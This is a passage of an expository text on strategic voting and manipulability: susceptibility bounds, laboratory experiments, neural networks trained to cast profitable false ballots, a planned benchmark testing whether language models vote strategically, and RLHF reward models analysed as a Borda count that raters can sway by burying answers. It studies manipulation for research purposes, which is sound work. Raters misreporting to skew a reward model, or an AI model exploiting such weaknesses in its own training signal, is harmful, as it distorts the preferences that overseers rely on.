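With four other voters, 6 of the 16 possible sequences of coin tosses are ties, or 37.5 per cent, and the approximation gives 39.9 per cent. The probability of a tie falls to about 2.5 per cent with 1,000 other voters and 0.08 per cent with 1,000,000. If she would pay 1,000 dollars to have b win instead of a, the lie is worth about 80 cents to her in the larger election.

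If each of the n other voters votes for a with probability p, the chance of a tie is $(4p(1-p))^{n/2}$ times what it is at p = 1/2. With expected shares of 49 and 51 per cent, this factor is 0.82 for 1,000 voters, so the chance of a tie is still 2.1 per cent. For a million voters, the chance is about 10⁻⁹⁰.

Few voters know p so exactly. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* cites an example from Chamberlain and Rothschild in which a voter thinks p could lie anywhere between 0.49 and 0.53. With a million other voters, candidate a could get any of about 40,000 totals, all roughly equally likely, and only one of them is a tie. The chance of a tie is therefore about 1 in 40,000, or 0.0025 per cent, and it falls in proportion to 1/n.

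### Susceptibility

Carroll (2012), in *Approaches to mechanism design with boundedly rational agents*, defines a rule's susceptibility as the most expected utility that any voter can gain by a false report. He measures utility on a scale from 0 to 1. The voter may hold any belief under which the other n reports are independent draws from one distribution φ over rankings. In symbols,

$$\sigma(f)=\max_{P,\,P',\,u,\,\varphi}\Big(E\big[u(f(P',\cdot))\big]-E\big[u(f(P,\cdot))\big]\Big),$$

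where P is her true ranking, P′ a false one, and u any utility function that fits P. As in d'Aspremont and Peleg's test, we can also do without utilities. Susceptibility is the most that a lie can add to her chance of getting one of her k best alternatives, for any k.

The measure is useful if lying has a drawback, such as the effort of working out a good lie or the discomfort of telling one. If this drawback outweighs σ for every voter, everyone is honest. This holds even if a voter expects others to lie, because φ describes what the others report, not what they think.

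In *A Quantitative Approach to Incentives*, Carroll (2013) calculates bounds for familiar rules. The table gives them for large electorates as multiples of t = √(2/(πn)), the tie probability above. The last column is for ten candidates and a million other voters.

| Rule with m candidates | Susceptibility | Ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | at most √(m/2) t | at most 0.18% |
| Copeland rule | at least about (m/3) t | at least 0.24% |
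| Borda count | at least (m−2)/2 t, rounded up to a whole multiple | at least 0.32% |
| Black's rule, for m ≥ 5 | same as Borda | at least 0.32% |
| Instant runoff | at least 2^((m−2)/2) t | at least 1.28% |

With three candidates, plurality's susceptibility exactly equals the tie probability when n is even. Several of the other rules do worse than plurality by this measure, despite their reputation for resisting manipulation.

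The Borda count does worse because one ballot can overturn several margins. Suppose there are ten candidates and every other voter puts a and b in the top two places, with either order equally likely. A voter who ranks a first and b second gives a one point more than b if she is honest and nine points more if she puts b last. Each of the other ballots moves the margin by one point, so if there is an even number of them, b's lead on those ballots is even. The lie changes the winner from b to a if that lead is 2, 4, 6 or 8, and each of these leads is about as likely as a tie.

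Under instant runoff, a tie between two minor candidates can decide everything. Suppose there are a million other voters with these expected shares:

| Share | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 13% | a, b, c, d |
| 13% | b, c, a, d |
| 24.5% | c, b, a, d |
| 49.5% | d, a, b, c |

If a is eliminated first, b takes a's votes, overtakes c, then takes c's votes and beats d. If b is eliminated first, c wins. A voter who ranks a, b, c, d therefore does better to vote for b if a and b are tied. A tie is more likely between two groups of about 130,000 than between two groups of 500,000, so her chance of changing the winner from c to b is about 0.16 per cent, twice the chance with two evenly matched leaders under plurality. With each extra candidate, Carroll can halve the size of the two smallest groups.

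With four or more candidates, the Simpson rule's susceptibility falls no faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of voters. Carroll's example uses a different belief for each size of electorate. Two groups of only about √n voters each, or 1,000 in a million, hold the decisive rankings, and the groups are quite often the same size. For a million voters, this belief raises a liar's chance of electing her favourite by roughly 0.3 percentage points, compared with a limit of 0.11 points for plurality with four candidates. Carroll proves a much smaller lower bound, about 0.0007 points, because his proof simplifies generously.

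He also constructs a rule for three candidates that is less susceptible to manipulation than plurality. Under his pair-or-plurality rule, a candidate needs a minimum number of first choices to be viable. If only two candidates are viable, the majority decides between them. If all three are, the rule uses plurality, except that ballots for a candidate just above the minimum count partly for their second choices. The voter who ranked c, b, a no longer has a reason to abandon c when c is not viable, because her honest ballot already counts for b against a. She can still gain when all three candidates have about a third of the votes, but the susceptibility is at most about ½√(3/(πn)), which is 0.05 per cent for a million voters instead of 0.08.

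According to *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, Carroll showed that the susceptibility of a deterministic, anonymous, Pareto optimal rule cannot shrink faster than n^(−3/2) as the number of voters, n, grows.

All these figures are for the belief that most favours the liar. For instant runoff with ten candidates, she has to expect two candidates to get about 0.2 per cent each and every further candidate to get about twice as much as the one before. In the German survey elections, by contrast, even coalitions could rarely manipulate instant runoff. Leverage ranks the rules in yet another order. Berker and colleagues found that under plurality a lie can have as much effect as honest votes from half the electorate, but only near a tie, and susceptibility discounts that case because it is unlikely.

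### Making the result slightly random

Carroll's analysis relies on the voter's uncertainty about the other ballots. A voter who knows every other ballot can still gain the full difference between two outcomes under any deterministic, non-dictatorial rule with at least three possible winners. In *Approximately Strategy-Proof Voting*, Birrell and Pass (2011) add chance to the rule to limit what even this voter can gain. They call a rule ε-strategy-proof if no lie can raise a voter's expected utility by more than ε, whatever the other ballots are.

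Their method works for any deterministic rule f with k possible winners. For each alternative j, let d(j) be the smallest number of ballots that would have to change for f to elect j. The honest winner has d = 0. The new rule draws the winner by lot, giving each alternative a weight of

$$\max\{1-\xi\,d(j),\,0\},\qquad \xi=\frac{\varepsilon}{k(k+1+\varepsilon)}.$$

One ballot changes each d(j) by at most one, so it can change the probabilities only slightly. Alternatives too far from winning have no chance.

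Birrell and Pass give the example of 100 million voters, three alternatives and ε = 0.001. An alternative can win only if changing about 12,000 ballots or fewer would elect it. They conclude that a candidate who wins by 12,500 votes is certain to be elected. Under plurality, however, one changed ballot can reduce a lead by two, so the lead has to be about twice that. In closer elections the rule picks the winner by lottery. If a leads b by 4,000 votes and c is far behind, changing about 2,000 ballots would elect b, so b has a weight of 0.83 and wins 45 per cent of the time.

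In a national election, this may be no worse than ordinary counting errors, but the method is useless for a committee. With 100 voters and three alternatives, ensuring that the winner could have won under the original rule with at most 20 ballots changed requires an ε of about 0.67, which lets a voter gain up to two thirds of the whole utility scale by voting strategically. Birrell and Pass prove that when ε is small, only dictatorial rules can be approximated by a method that elects the original rule's winner with some fixed, high probability in every profile.

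Birrell and Pass also claim that if ε is below 1/(nk³), the only ε-strategy-proof rules are Gibbard's mixtures of unilateral and duple rules. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* puts the limit at order 1/n². Taken literally, neither version can be right. A counterexample is the rule that uses plurality with probability ε and random dictatorship otherwise. Nobody can gain more than ε under it, however small ε is, yet it is not one of Gibbard's mixtures. It always elects a unanimous favourite, so it cannot contain a duple rule. It also cannot be a mixture of unilateral rules alone, because a ballot's effect in such a mixture does not depend on the other ballots, and under plurality it does. The proof by Birrell and Pass considers only voters with evenly spaced utilities, whereas Gibbard's theorem requires honesty to be best for all utilities. The counterexample is of little use to a designer, however,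 because it is almost the same as random dictatorship.

### Large markets and large elections

In 2019 the economists Eduardo Azevedo and Eric Budish published a weaker condition, strategy-proofness in the large. It covers every distribution φ that gives each possible report a positive probability, and every tolerance δ above zero. For each such φ and δ, there must be a number n₀ such that, with n₀ or more participants, no one can expect to gain more than δ by lying when the others' reports are drawn independently from φ.

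The order matters because n₀ may depend on φ. Carroll fixes the number of voters first and then looks for the worst belief. Suppose a club uses plurality unless all ballots but one are identical, in which case the second choice on the remaining ballot wins. A voter who ranks c, b, a and is certain that everyone else will report a, b, c should report b, c, a, which elects c instead of b. The rule's susceptibility is therefore 1 for a club of any size. But for any fixed φ that gives all rankings a chance, the probability that everyone else casts the same ballot goes to zero as the club grows, so the rule passes Azevedo and Budish's test.

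The test's main applications are to markets. A pay-as-bid auction of many identical items fails because each winner pays what she bid, so she should bid less than the item is worth to her however many rivals she has. An auction in which all winners pay the same price passes because one bidder among many has almost no effect on that price and can safely bid what the item is worth to her. The Boston mechanism for school places fails. It fills schools with the children who rank them first, so a family that ranks a popular school first and is rejected may also lose a place at its second choice. Deferred acceptance, in which schools hold places provisionally until all applications are in, passes.

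The test is too easy for voting rules because every anonymous rule passes it, including absurd ones. An anonymous rule uses only the number of ballots for each ranking. Under a fixed φ that includes every ranking, these numbers vary by roughly √n, so changing one ballot changes the probability of any result by at most an amount proportional to 1/√n. The test can distinguish between auctions because a bidder's own report still affects what she pays or receives, whereas all voters share one result.

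### From almost no gain to none

In 2011, Andrew McLennan reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. Leung, Lui and Pass (2018) report his theorem in *Stronger Impossibility Results for Strategy-Proof Voting with i.i.d. Beliefs*. With at least three candidates, an anonymous, Pareto optimal rule must be random dictatorship if it gives no voter any expected gain from lying, whatever single distribution the voter believes the others' rankings are independently drawn from.

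The beliefs are the same as Carroll's, but McLennan requires a gain of exactly zero. To see why this makes such a difference, we can start from Mishra's point that, if voters are to be honest, switching two neighbours in a ranking cannot change the probability that a third alternative, z, wins. Under an anonymous rule, this change in probability is a sum with one term for each possible set of ballots from the others:

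$$\sum_{\text{sets of ballots}} (\text{probability of the set under }\varphi)\times(\text{effect of the switch on } z).$$

Each probability is a different product of powers of the numbers in φ, so the sum is a polynomial in those numbers. A polynomial of this form can be zero for every φ only if all its coefficients are zero. The switch must therefore have no effect on z whatever the other ballots are, however unlikely. One tie is enough to show that plurality fails this condition. When a and b are tied and a would win the tie-break, switching from c, b, a to b, c, a stops a from winning.

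Requiring zero gain for all these beliefs amounts to a requirement about individual profiles, much like the one that led Gibbard to his mixtures. Susceptibility weights a tie by its probability, which is small in a large electorate. A rule's susceptibility can therefore approach zero without the rule becoming more like random dictatorship. A designer who wanted to remove a gain of at most 0.08 per cent in an electorate of a million would have to accept that a candidate with a tenth of the first choices wins one time in ten.

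Relaxing the other conditions slightly doesn't help. Instead of Pareto optimality, Leung and colleagues require only that each candidate x wins with probability at least 1−ε in at least one profile where everyone ranks x first. They prove that the rule's probabilities must still be within a constant multiple of ε of random dictatorship's in every profile.

In Leung and colleagues' proof, exact honesty implies that swapping two neighbours below x on a ballot cannot change x's chance of winning. A series of such swaps leads from the one profile in the requirement to any other in which everyone ranks x first, so x wins with probability at least 1−ε in all of them. They note that adding error terms to McLennan's proof would only put the rule within a multiple of εn, which is useless if ε is 1/n. Under their version, a rule cannot escape the theorem by ignoring a unanimous favourite once in every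 n elections.

### Beliefs in round numbers

The polynomial argument requires that voters be able to hold any belief, including one in which b has a share of exactly 40.2517 per cent. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs*, by the same three computer scientists, instead assumes that beliefs are α-coarse, meaning that their probabilities lie on an evenly spaced grid with steps of at least α, for example whole percentages. The paper constructs anonymous rules that give such voters no reason to lie, provided the electorate is large enough for the chosen α.

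Under a voting rule called repeated plurality elimination, the leader wins if they are ahead by more than a set margin, which is a little larger than the usual random variation of around √n votes. Otherwise, the rule eliminates every candidate who trails the leader by more than that margin and recounts first choices among those who remain. If nobody else can be eliminated, it applies ordinary plurality.

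With a margin of 5,000 votes in an electorate of a million, the voter who ranks c, b, a and expects an even split between a and b can now vote honestly. The two leaders will almost certainly finish within 5,000 votes of each other, so c drops out and her ballot counts for b. If she expects shares of 49 and 51 per cent, the leader should win by about 20,000 votes, and her ballot won't matter.

But the margin only moves the point at which one ballot decides the election. Suppose she expects 40.25 per cent for a, 39.75 per cent for b and 20 per cent for c, and all of c's supporters prefer b to a. If a leads by more than 5,000 votes, a wins at once. If not, c drops out and b wins easily. Her vote for b has roughly a 0.04 per cent chance of deciding the election by bringing the lead down to 5,000. A voter who thinks in whole percentages cannot hold this belief. She might expect 40 per cent for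 each leader, or 41 and 39, and both are far from the margin.

Whether real voters' beliefs are coarse enough depends on their information. If a voter bases her belief on the frequencies in a poll of 1,000 people, her possible beliefs differ in steps of 0.1 per cent. In an electorate of a million, one step is 1,000 votes, which is no more than the random variation in the lead, so no margin can reliably separate a dead heat from the next possible belief. In an electorate of 100 million, a step is 100,000 votes and the random variation is only about 10,000. The more precise the poll, the larger the electorate must be for a step to exceed the random variation.

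The method first reduces the possible gain to an exponentially small amount. To remove the rest, it uses, with very small probability, a second rule that strictly rewards honest rankings. This works only if a voter's utilities for any two candidates are either equal or at least α apart, since the reward for honesty has to outweigh the remaining gain. The combined rule can elect a candidate whom everyone likes less than another, but by the paper's estimate the probability of this is around 2⁻¹⁰⁰ for electorates above 10,000. Gaining support can also hurt a candidate, as in instant runoff, because moving someone up on a ballot may change who is eliminated.

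The paper suggests that the similarity between these rules and real ones may help explain why voters don't misreport much. But ordinary instant runoff has no safety margin, so a tie between two minor candidates can still decide the election, as in Carroll's example.

### High stakes, blocs and shared opinions

Susceptibility is a share of what is at stake for the voter, and the stakes may grow with the electorate. Suppose she cares about everyone affected and thinks b would be worth 10 dollars more than a to each of a million people. If she expects an even split between a and b, voting for b instead of c is worth about 8,000 dollars by her estimate. If she thinks a's support lies somewhere between 49 and 53 per cent, it is worth about 250 dollars. This figure stays the same as the population grows, because the chance of a tie falls as fast as the total benefit rises. If she is certain the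 split is 49 to 51 per cent, voting for b instead of c is worth nothing.

A voter will forgo a small gain from misreporting only if she has a stronger reason to be honest. When c has no chance, an honest vote for c achieves nothing, and she has already made the journey to the polling station. Marking b instead takes no extra effort, so even a gain of 80 cents is enough to sway her unless she minds lying. Carroll's argument therefore works only if misreporting has a drawback that outweighs the gain for every voter whose honesty the designer relies on.

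Organised groups have far more to gain than individuals. The table shows the chance that supporters of c can elect b instead of a by switching together when there are a million other voters.

| Belief about the others | One voter | A bloc of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Each tosses a fair coin | 0.08% | 34% |
| Expected shares of 49% and 51% | practically zero | practically zero |
| a's support is between 49% and 53% | 0.0025% | 1.25% |

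Birrell and Pass's randomised rules limit the gains of groups as well as individuals, but they may elect a candidate who would win under honest voting only if some ballots were changed. The number of changed ballots that must be allowed rises with the square of the group's size. In their example with 100 million voters, limiting the total gain of a group of ten to 0.001 means allowing up to about 1.2 million changed ballots. For a group of 100 the figure is 120 million, which is more than the number of voters, so the guarantee no longer restricts who can win.

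Shared opinions affect the chance of a tie in two ways. A common lean that voters cannot predict makes a tie less likely than if they voted by coin toss, but much more likely than a known lean of the same size would. *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* covers this case, since a rule that keeps a voter honest under each of several coarse beliefs also does so if she is unsure which is right. Voters who copy one another reduce the effective size of the electorate. If a million people follow 1,000 local leaders, each with 1,000 followers, and each leader is equally likely to choose either side, the chance of a tie is 2.5 per cent, the same as with 1,000 independent voters. With a million independent voters, it would be 0.08 per cent.

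## 2009–2025: what people and trained networks achieve with limited information

Susceptibility describes a voter who always finds her best lie, but real voters may overlook it, distrust their information or prefer to be honest. Experimenters have tested whether people find and use such lies in the laboratory, where they pay participants according to who wins and so know everyone's true ranking. Other researchers have used computers to find out how well a partly informed voter could do.

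### Committees of three

In *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, Kube and Puppe (2008) put 144 people, almost all students, into committees of three that used the Borda count. Member A ranked a, b, c, d, member B ranked b, a, c, d, and member C ranked c, b, a, d. A knew all three rankings, while B and C knew only their own.

If everyone is honest, b wins with 7 points, against 6 for a and 5 for c. If A instead reports the ranking a, d, c, b, then a wins with 6 points, and b and c get 5 each. This lie was worth 1.50 euros to A.

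In half of the sessions, A also saw the other two ballots before voting. When those ballots gave A a chance to gain by lying, A took it about half the time. In the other sessions, A had to guess how B and C would vote, and lies of this kind were much rarer. A's 72 ballots in those sessions were as follows:

| A's ballot | Number |
|---|---|
| Would elect a if B and C are honest | 10 |
| Honest | 17 |
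| Puts b first | 34 |
| No clear pattern | 11 |

The most common ballot was therefore a lie in favour of b, which honest voting would have elected anyway. This lie raises b's lead from one point to three. The profitable lie puts a only one point ahead, so c wins if B happens to swap a and c. A would lose more from c's victory than from settling for b. Kube and Puppe call voters who choose the safer lie satisficers, because they try to secure an acceptable result instead of the best one.

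Their caution was reasonable, because about a quarter of the uninformed voters' ballots were false. If B and C are each honest with probability 0.75, both are honest only 56 per cent of the time. To test whether B and C were voting falsely to obstruct an informed colleague, Kube and Puppe repeated the experiment with 96 new subjects, who all knew that nobody had extra information. B and C were honest about as often as before. Several subjects' comments suggested that they found it hard to just report their preferences when they had come to take part.

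Kube and Puppe also varied the payoffs. In some sessions all three members earned equal amounts if a won, and in others they earned equal amounts if b won. This did not significantly affect how often A manipulated the result.

They treat the figure of about one half as an upper limit for manipulation in practice, because A's task could hardly have been easier. That goes too far, since each subject played A once, for a possible gain of 1.50 euros, and learned the results only at the end. People with more practice or more at stake might lie more often.

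### Plurality with and without a poll

Tyszler and Schram (2015), in *Information and strategic voting*, studied larger groups. Their 288 students formed 24 electorates of 12, and each electorate held 40 plurality elections. Before each election, a computer randomly assigned each voter one of the rankings abc, bca or cab. Voters earned 10 points if their favourite won and 1 point if their last choice won. A second choice was worth 3 points in half of the electorates and 8 in the others. Half of the electorates received an exact poll of how many voters had each ranking.

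The table shows how often people voted for their second choice.

| Value of the second choice | No poll | Exact poll |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 5% | 17% |
| 8 points | 19% | 25% |

Without a poll, a voter who expects the others to be honest does best to be honest too, however much she likes her second choice. But many voters whose second choice was worth 8 points voted for it. Tyszler and Schram explain this with a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when they would lose more by them. A voter loses little by voting for a second choice that is worth nearly as much as her favourite. With an error rate set from an earlier trial in Brazil, the model predicted 6 and 16 per cent for the first row of the table, close to the actual results. For the second row it predicted 31 per cent in both cases, which was too high.

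When voters had a poll, supporters of the least popular candidate voted for their second choice more than half of the time, and supporters of the leader almost never did. Suppose five voters rank a, b, c, four rank b, c, a and three rank c, a, b. The three supporters of c can vote for their second choice, a, who is already ahead, while the four supporters of b can vote for c to try to stop a. Voters like c's supporters, whose second choice was the leader, voted strategically 44 per cent of the time when their second choice was worth 3 points and 63 per cent when it was worth 8. Voters like b's supporters, who ranked the leader last, did so 29 and 38 per cent of the time.

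Many false votes in this experiment went to the candidate who was already winning, as they did in the committees of three. The candidate who would have won an honest vote won 93 to 96 per cent of the elections with a poll and 72 to 88 per cent without one. (If two candidates were tied for first choices, Tyszler and Schram counted the one whom the remaining voters preferred.) They conclude that publishing a poll is enough for voting to aggregate preferences correctly. But this conclusion assumes that the honest plurality winner is the correct choice. In the example with twelve voters, that winner is a, although seven of the twelve prefer c to a. The ballots also become a less accurate record of what people want, even though the outcome changes less.

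The voting rule affects how well people respond to one another. Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared plurality, approval voting and the Borda count in the laboratory. Subjects chose the ballot that served them best most often under plurality and least often under the Borda count. They also voted honestly most often under plurality and least often under the Borda count.

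### Computing the best lie

A group with a computer can do better than these subjects. In *Bayesian Vote Manipulation*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2012) consider a coalition that wants to elect a particular candidate and has a probability distribution over everyone else's ballots. Their program draws several hundred elections from this distribution and looks for the coalition ballots that would elect the candidate in as many of them as possible. Under the Borda count, all the members put their candidate first. The hard part is filling the lower places without knowing which rival will be the most dangerous.

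The group's best strategy can be worked out mathematically when there are three candidates and all rankings are equally likely. Suppose ten people who rank d, x, y want to elect d, and the number of other voters is even. Five of them should report d, x, y and the other five d, y, x, so that the group gives x and y the same number of points. Half of the group therefore lies, although a lone voter with the same beliefs would have no reason to.

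Lu and colleagues then tested their program on ballots from the Dublin West constituency in Ireland's 2002 election, which had nine candidates. They fitted a statistical model to 3,000 ballots, as a well-funded campaign might do with a survey, and used it to choose ballots for ten manipulators. They tried these ballots against random groups of 100 to 1,000 real voters. The manipulators often succeeded if their candidate was one of the two most popular, but did much worse with the fifth most popular. The average loss to the honest voters, measured by the winner's Borda score, was never much more than 3 per cent.

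Simulated elections with six candidates gave similar results. In the simulations summarised below, the honest voters' rankings are drawn at random around a common ranking. Each pair of candidates that a ranking orders differently from the common one makes that ranking 0.8 times as likely. Ten manipulators try to elect the candidate who is second in the common ranking.

| Honest voters | Chance that the manipulators elect their candidate | Average loss of Borda score |
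|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 4.0% |
| 200 | 41% | 1.4% |
| 300 | 25% | 0.6% |
| 400 | 13% | 0.25% |
| 500 | 8% | 0.13% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that manipulation does little damage even when it is likely to succeed. A coalition can elect only a candidate who was already close to winning, and such a candidate must be nearly as popular as the winner under honest voting.

This reasoning depends on using Borda scores to measure welfare. Suppose 51 voters rank a, b, c and 49 rank b, a, c. The Borda scores are 151 for a and 149 for b, so electing b instead of a reduces the score by only 1.3 per cent. But suppose each of the 51 gets a utility of 1 from a and 0 from b, while each of the 49 gets 1 from b and 0.99 from a. Electing b then reduces total utility from 99.5 to 49. Borda scores, like a count of places, treat all steps in a ranking as equal, so they do not reflect the size of this loss.

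The figures also compare an election with the ten manipulators to one without them. Ten honest supporters of the same candidate would have changed some results too, so lying accounts for only part of the success rates and the losses.

### Gains in large elections

Andrew Eggers and Tobias Nowacki estimated how much voters could gain from strategic voting in national politics, using the preferences of about 220,000 voters from 160 election surveys (*How much of an incentive to vote strategically is there*, JOP Blog). For each voter, they calculated how much the best ballot would add to her expected utility compared with an honest one. They repeated this for plurality and instant runoff, varying how precise voters' beliefs about the result were and how much others voted strategically.

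When beliefs were fairly precise and few others voted strategically, the average gain was about five times as high under plurality as under instant runoff. The difference was larger when beliefs were vaguer and more of the others voted strategically. Ballots transfer under instant runoff, so a supporter of a weak candidate usually has no reason to abandon that candidate. An exception is when her favourite could knock out the only candidate able to beat the one she likes least.

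But when beliefs were precise and everyone else was honest, more voters could gain by lying under instant runoff than under plurality, though they gained less. Eggers and Nowacki found that these opportunities tended to disappear as beliefs became vaguer or other people voted more strategically. A reformer who wants as few voters as possible to be able to gain would therefore prefer plurality, while one who wants the lowest average gain would prefer instant runoff.

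*The probability of casting a pivotal vote* reports simulations in which a single ballot is about equally likely to be decisive under the two systems, and suggests that they may offer similar strategic opportunities. The simulations do not refute the fivefold difference, because a decisive ballot may well be an honest one. Under instant runoff, for example, an honest ballot can still decide the final round after the voter's favourite has been eliminated.

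### Networks that learn to lie

The most systematic comparison of voting rules under limited information is *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, 2024). The researchers trained more than 100,000 neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Each network received a voter's utilities and some poll information, then chose which ranking of the candidates to report. With six candidates, there are 720 possible rankings. The networks trained on simulated elections for which the researchers had already worked out the best ballots.

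The elections had three to six candidates and between 5 and 21 voters, with everyone else voting honestly and ties settled by lot. Holliday and colleagues trained separate networks for each rule, kind of information and size of election, and they used 26 network sizes to see how much capacity each task needed. They measured a network's profit in an election as

$$\frac{E[u(\text{winner with its ballot})]-E[u(\text{winner with an honest ballot})]}{u(\text{best candidate})-u(\text{worst candidate})}.$$

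The profit is negative if the lie backfires and zero if the network votes honestly. The researchers averaged this profit over thousands of new elections and compared it with the profit of an ideal manipulator who sees all the ballots.

The eight rules included plurality, instant runoff, the Borda count, Black's rule and the Simpson rule, which Holliday and colleagues call Minimax. The other three, like Black's rule and the Simpson rule, elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Nanson's rule repeatedly eliminates the candidates whose Borda scores are below average. Split Cycle ignores the narrowest majority in every cycle and elects whoever is then unbeaten. Stable Voting chooses among the Split Cycle winners if there are several.

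| What the network knew | How useful it was |
|---|---|
| The honest winners | Gave 30 to 40% of the ideal manipulator's profit under instant runoff, but little or nothing under the Simpson rule and Split Cycle |
| The order of the candidates by first choices | About as useful against plurality as the exact numbers |
| The number of first choices for each candidate | With six candidates, of real use only against plurality |
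| Who beats whom by a majority | Enough to profit under all eight rules in two of the three models of voters' preferences |
| The order of the majorities by size | About as useful against the Borda count and Black's rule as their exact sizes |
| The exact size of each majority | Much better than knowing only who beats whom, but only against the Borda count and Black's rule |

The networks gained most from manipulating the Borda count and plurality. They also did well under Black's rule, which sometimes falls back on the Borda count. They gained little under instant runoff, although the ideal manipulator could gain more from it than from some of the other rules. The Simpson rule and Split Cycle were the hardest to manipulate overall. In the third model, which places voters and candidates on a plane and assumes that voters prefer whoever is closest, even the best networks could not gain by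 manipulating these two rules or Nanson's.

Exploiting Stable Voting took larger networks than exploiting the Borda count. In the other two models, networks also learned to profit from Nanson's rule, for which finding a successful lie is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow. With more candidates, the ideal manipulator's profit rose, but the networks captured a smaller share of it.

These networks had more information than the polls gave them. Holliday and colleagues trained and tested each one on elections generated by the same model, so it had in effect learned the correct prior, which a committee member who has seen only a few elections could not do. But a network's failure to find a profitable lie doesn't prove that none exists, and a different kind of network might find one.

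### Why the Borda count looks both bad and good

Berker and colleagues found that, in large electorates, the Borda count scores better on manipulation leverage than any other kind of rule they examined, but it was also one of the easiest for the networks to exploit. An example with a committee of eleven shows how both can be true.

Suppose one member ranks the candidates a, b, c, d. She knows that all ten others put a and b in the first two places, and she thinks each of them is equally likely to prefer a or b. Under the Borda count, she should bury b by ranking it last. If six of the others prefer b, this turns a 28–27 win for b into a 27–26 win for a. The chance of such a split is 21 per cent, and with any other split the lie does not change the winner. To find this lie, she needs to know only that a and b are the two serious candidates.

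But the lie does not replace many honest votes. If she voted honestly and brought one like-minded neighbour, a would tie with b, and with two neighbours a would win outright. The networks' gains depend on how often a poorly informed voter can find a lie that works and how much she benefits when it does, whereas leverage measures how many honest votes the best lie can replace. Under the Borda count, many lies are easy to find, but each can overcome only a small margin.

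Burying never works under instant runoff. A successful lie usually depends on who will be eliminated next and where that candidate's ballots will go, and a voter with a rough poll may not know this. In the rare case where she does, one lie can have the same effect as far more honest votes than it could under the Borda count.

The table compares four rules. The middle column is for 21 voters and six candidates, the largest elections that the networks faced.

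| Rule | Most honest votes a lie can be worth | Networks' success |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | 4 | High |
| Plurality | 10 | High |
| Simpson rule | about 17 | Low |
| Instant runoff | 20 | Low |

Plurality does poorly by both measures. Which of the other rules to choose depends on what voters can do besides lying. If the members of a committee know roughly who the front-runners are and cannot bring in more voters, the networks' results are the better guide. Leverage matters more when people can add to their votes, as shareholders can by buying shares. It also matters to a party that may lose supporters if it tells them to vote tactically, which Berker and colleagues say has happened to parties in Australia.

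People may not find the same lies as the networks, which were trained on hundreds of thousands of elections. Bassi's subjects chose their best ballot least often under the Borda count.

### Language models as voters

Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, can read a description of an election and cast a ballot without special training. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues designed a test of whether they vote strategically (*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, 2026). The model receives a ranking of the candidates to treat as its true preferences, the ballots of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-break. The test includes 600 elections with three to five candidates, under plurality, the Borda count, approval voting, instant runoff and the Copeland rule. In half of the elections, the model can get a result it prefers by casting an untruthful ballot.

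There are at most 120 possible ballots, so a scoring program can try them all. It records whether the model finds a profitable lie, whether it finds the best one, and whether it lies when there is nothing to gain. The model votes in each election under each of four instructions: to follow its true ranking, to get the best winner it can, to remember that honest voting is important, and to act as an expert on voting theory.

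Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published the design but no results for any language model, and they found no peer-reviewed study that reports such success rates. They do report that in elections where a voter can gain by lying, a random ballot succeeds 22 per cent of the time on average, with rates from 13 per cent under the Borda count to 30 per cent under instant runoff. A model would have to do better than this to show any skill. The low figure for the Borda count suggests that few of the possible ballots work under that rule, even though the networks learned to recognise good ones easily.

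A language model may cast a false ballot by accident rather than as a strategy. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite research by Yang and co-authors, who found that models' votes change with the order of the options and with the character the model plays. Such variation will sometimes produce a false ballot. Counting how often a model votes falsely when no false ballot can help it should reveal these accidents.

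The planned test also limits each reply to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, which leaves little room to compare the 120 possible ballots. A model that can write and run its own code could check them all, as the scoring program does. Because the model is given all the other voters' ballots, good results would not show that it could manipulate an election if it had only a poll.

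## 2023–2026: raters who misreport when AI models are trained on preferences

Companies train AI chatbots partly on people's opinions of the chatbots' answers. Raters disagree, so the training has to combine their opinions, and a rater who understands how they are combined may have a reason to misreport hers. Since 2023, researchers have analysed this training as a kind of election.

### From comparisons to a voting rule

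The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices. Training then adjusts the AI model so that its answers get higher scores.

Developers usually get the scores by assuming that a rater prefers answer x to answer y with probability

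$$\sigma(r(x)-r(y))=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}},$$

where r(x) and r(y) are the scores. This is the Bradley–Terry model. Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of one point gives the better answer 73 per cent. The reward model uses the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

If all raters had the same taste and made only occasional mistakes, the scores would measure that taste. When raters disagree, the reward model still gives each answer a single score, without information about who made which choice. If the AI model then gives the answer with the highest score, the whole procedure is a voting rule.

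Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this rule is the Borda count. At the best-fitting scores, the number of comparisons that each answer should win according to the model equals the number it actually wins. If p(x, y) is the share of raters who prefer x to y, then for every answer x

$$\sum_{y\neq x}\sigma(r(x)-r(y))=\sum_{y\neq x}p(x,y).$$

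The right-hand side is x's Borda score divided by the number of raters. Suppose the reward model scores x no higher than z. Then x's predicted chance of beating any third answer is no better than z's, and its predicted chance of beating z is at most even. The left-hand side is therefore no larger for x than for z, which means x's Borda score is no larger than z's. So the reward model's scores and the Borda scores rank the answers in the same order.

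The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any answer any score. It also allows for the usual small penalty on large scores, which keeps them finite when one answer wins every comparison.

### Burying an answer

We can treat the five voters in Election 1 as five equally large groups of raters, and a, b and c as three answers to one question. Three groups rank them a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. The table shows each answer's Borda score and its score from the reward model, where b's score is set to zero.

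| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest: Borda score | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Everyone is honest: reward | −0.31 | 0 | −1.55 |
| Two groups report a, c, b: Borda score | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Two groups report a, c, b: reward | 0.27 | 0 | −0.27 |

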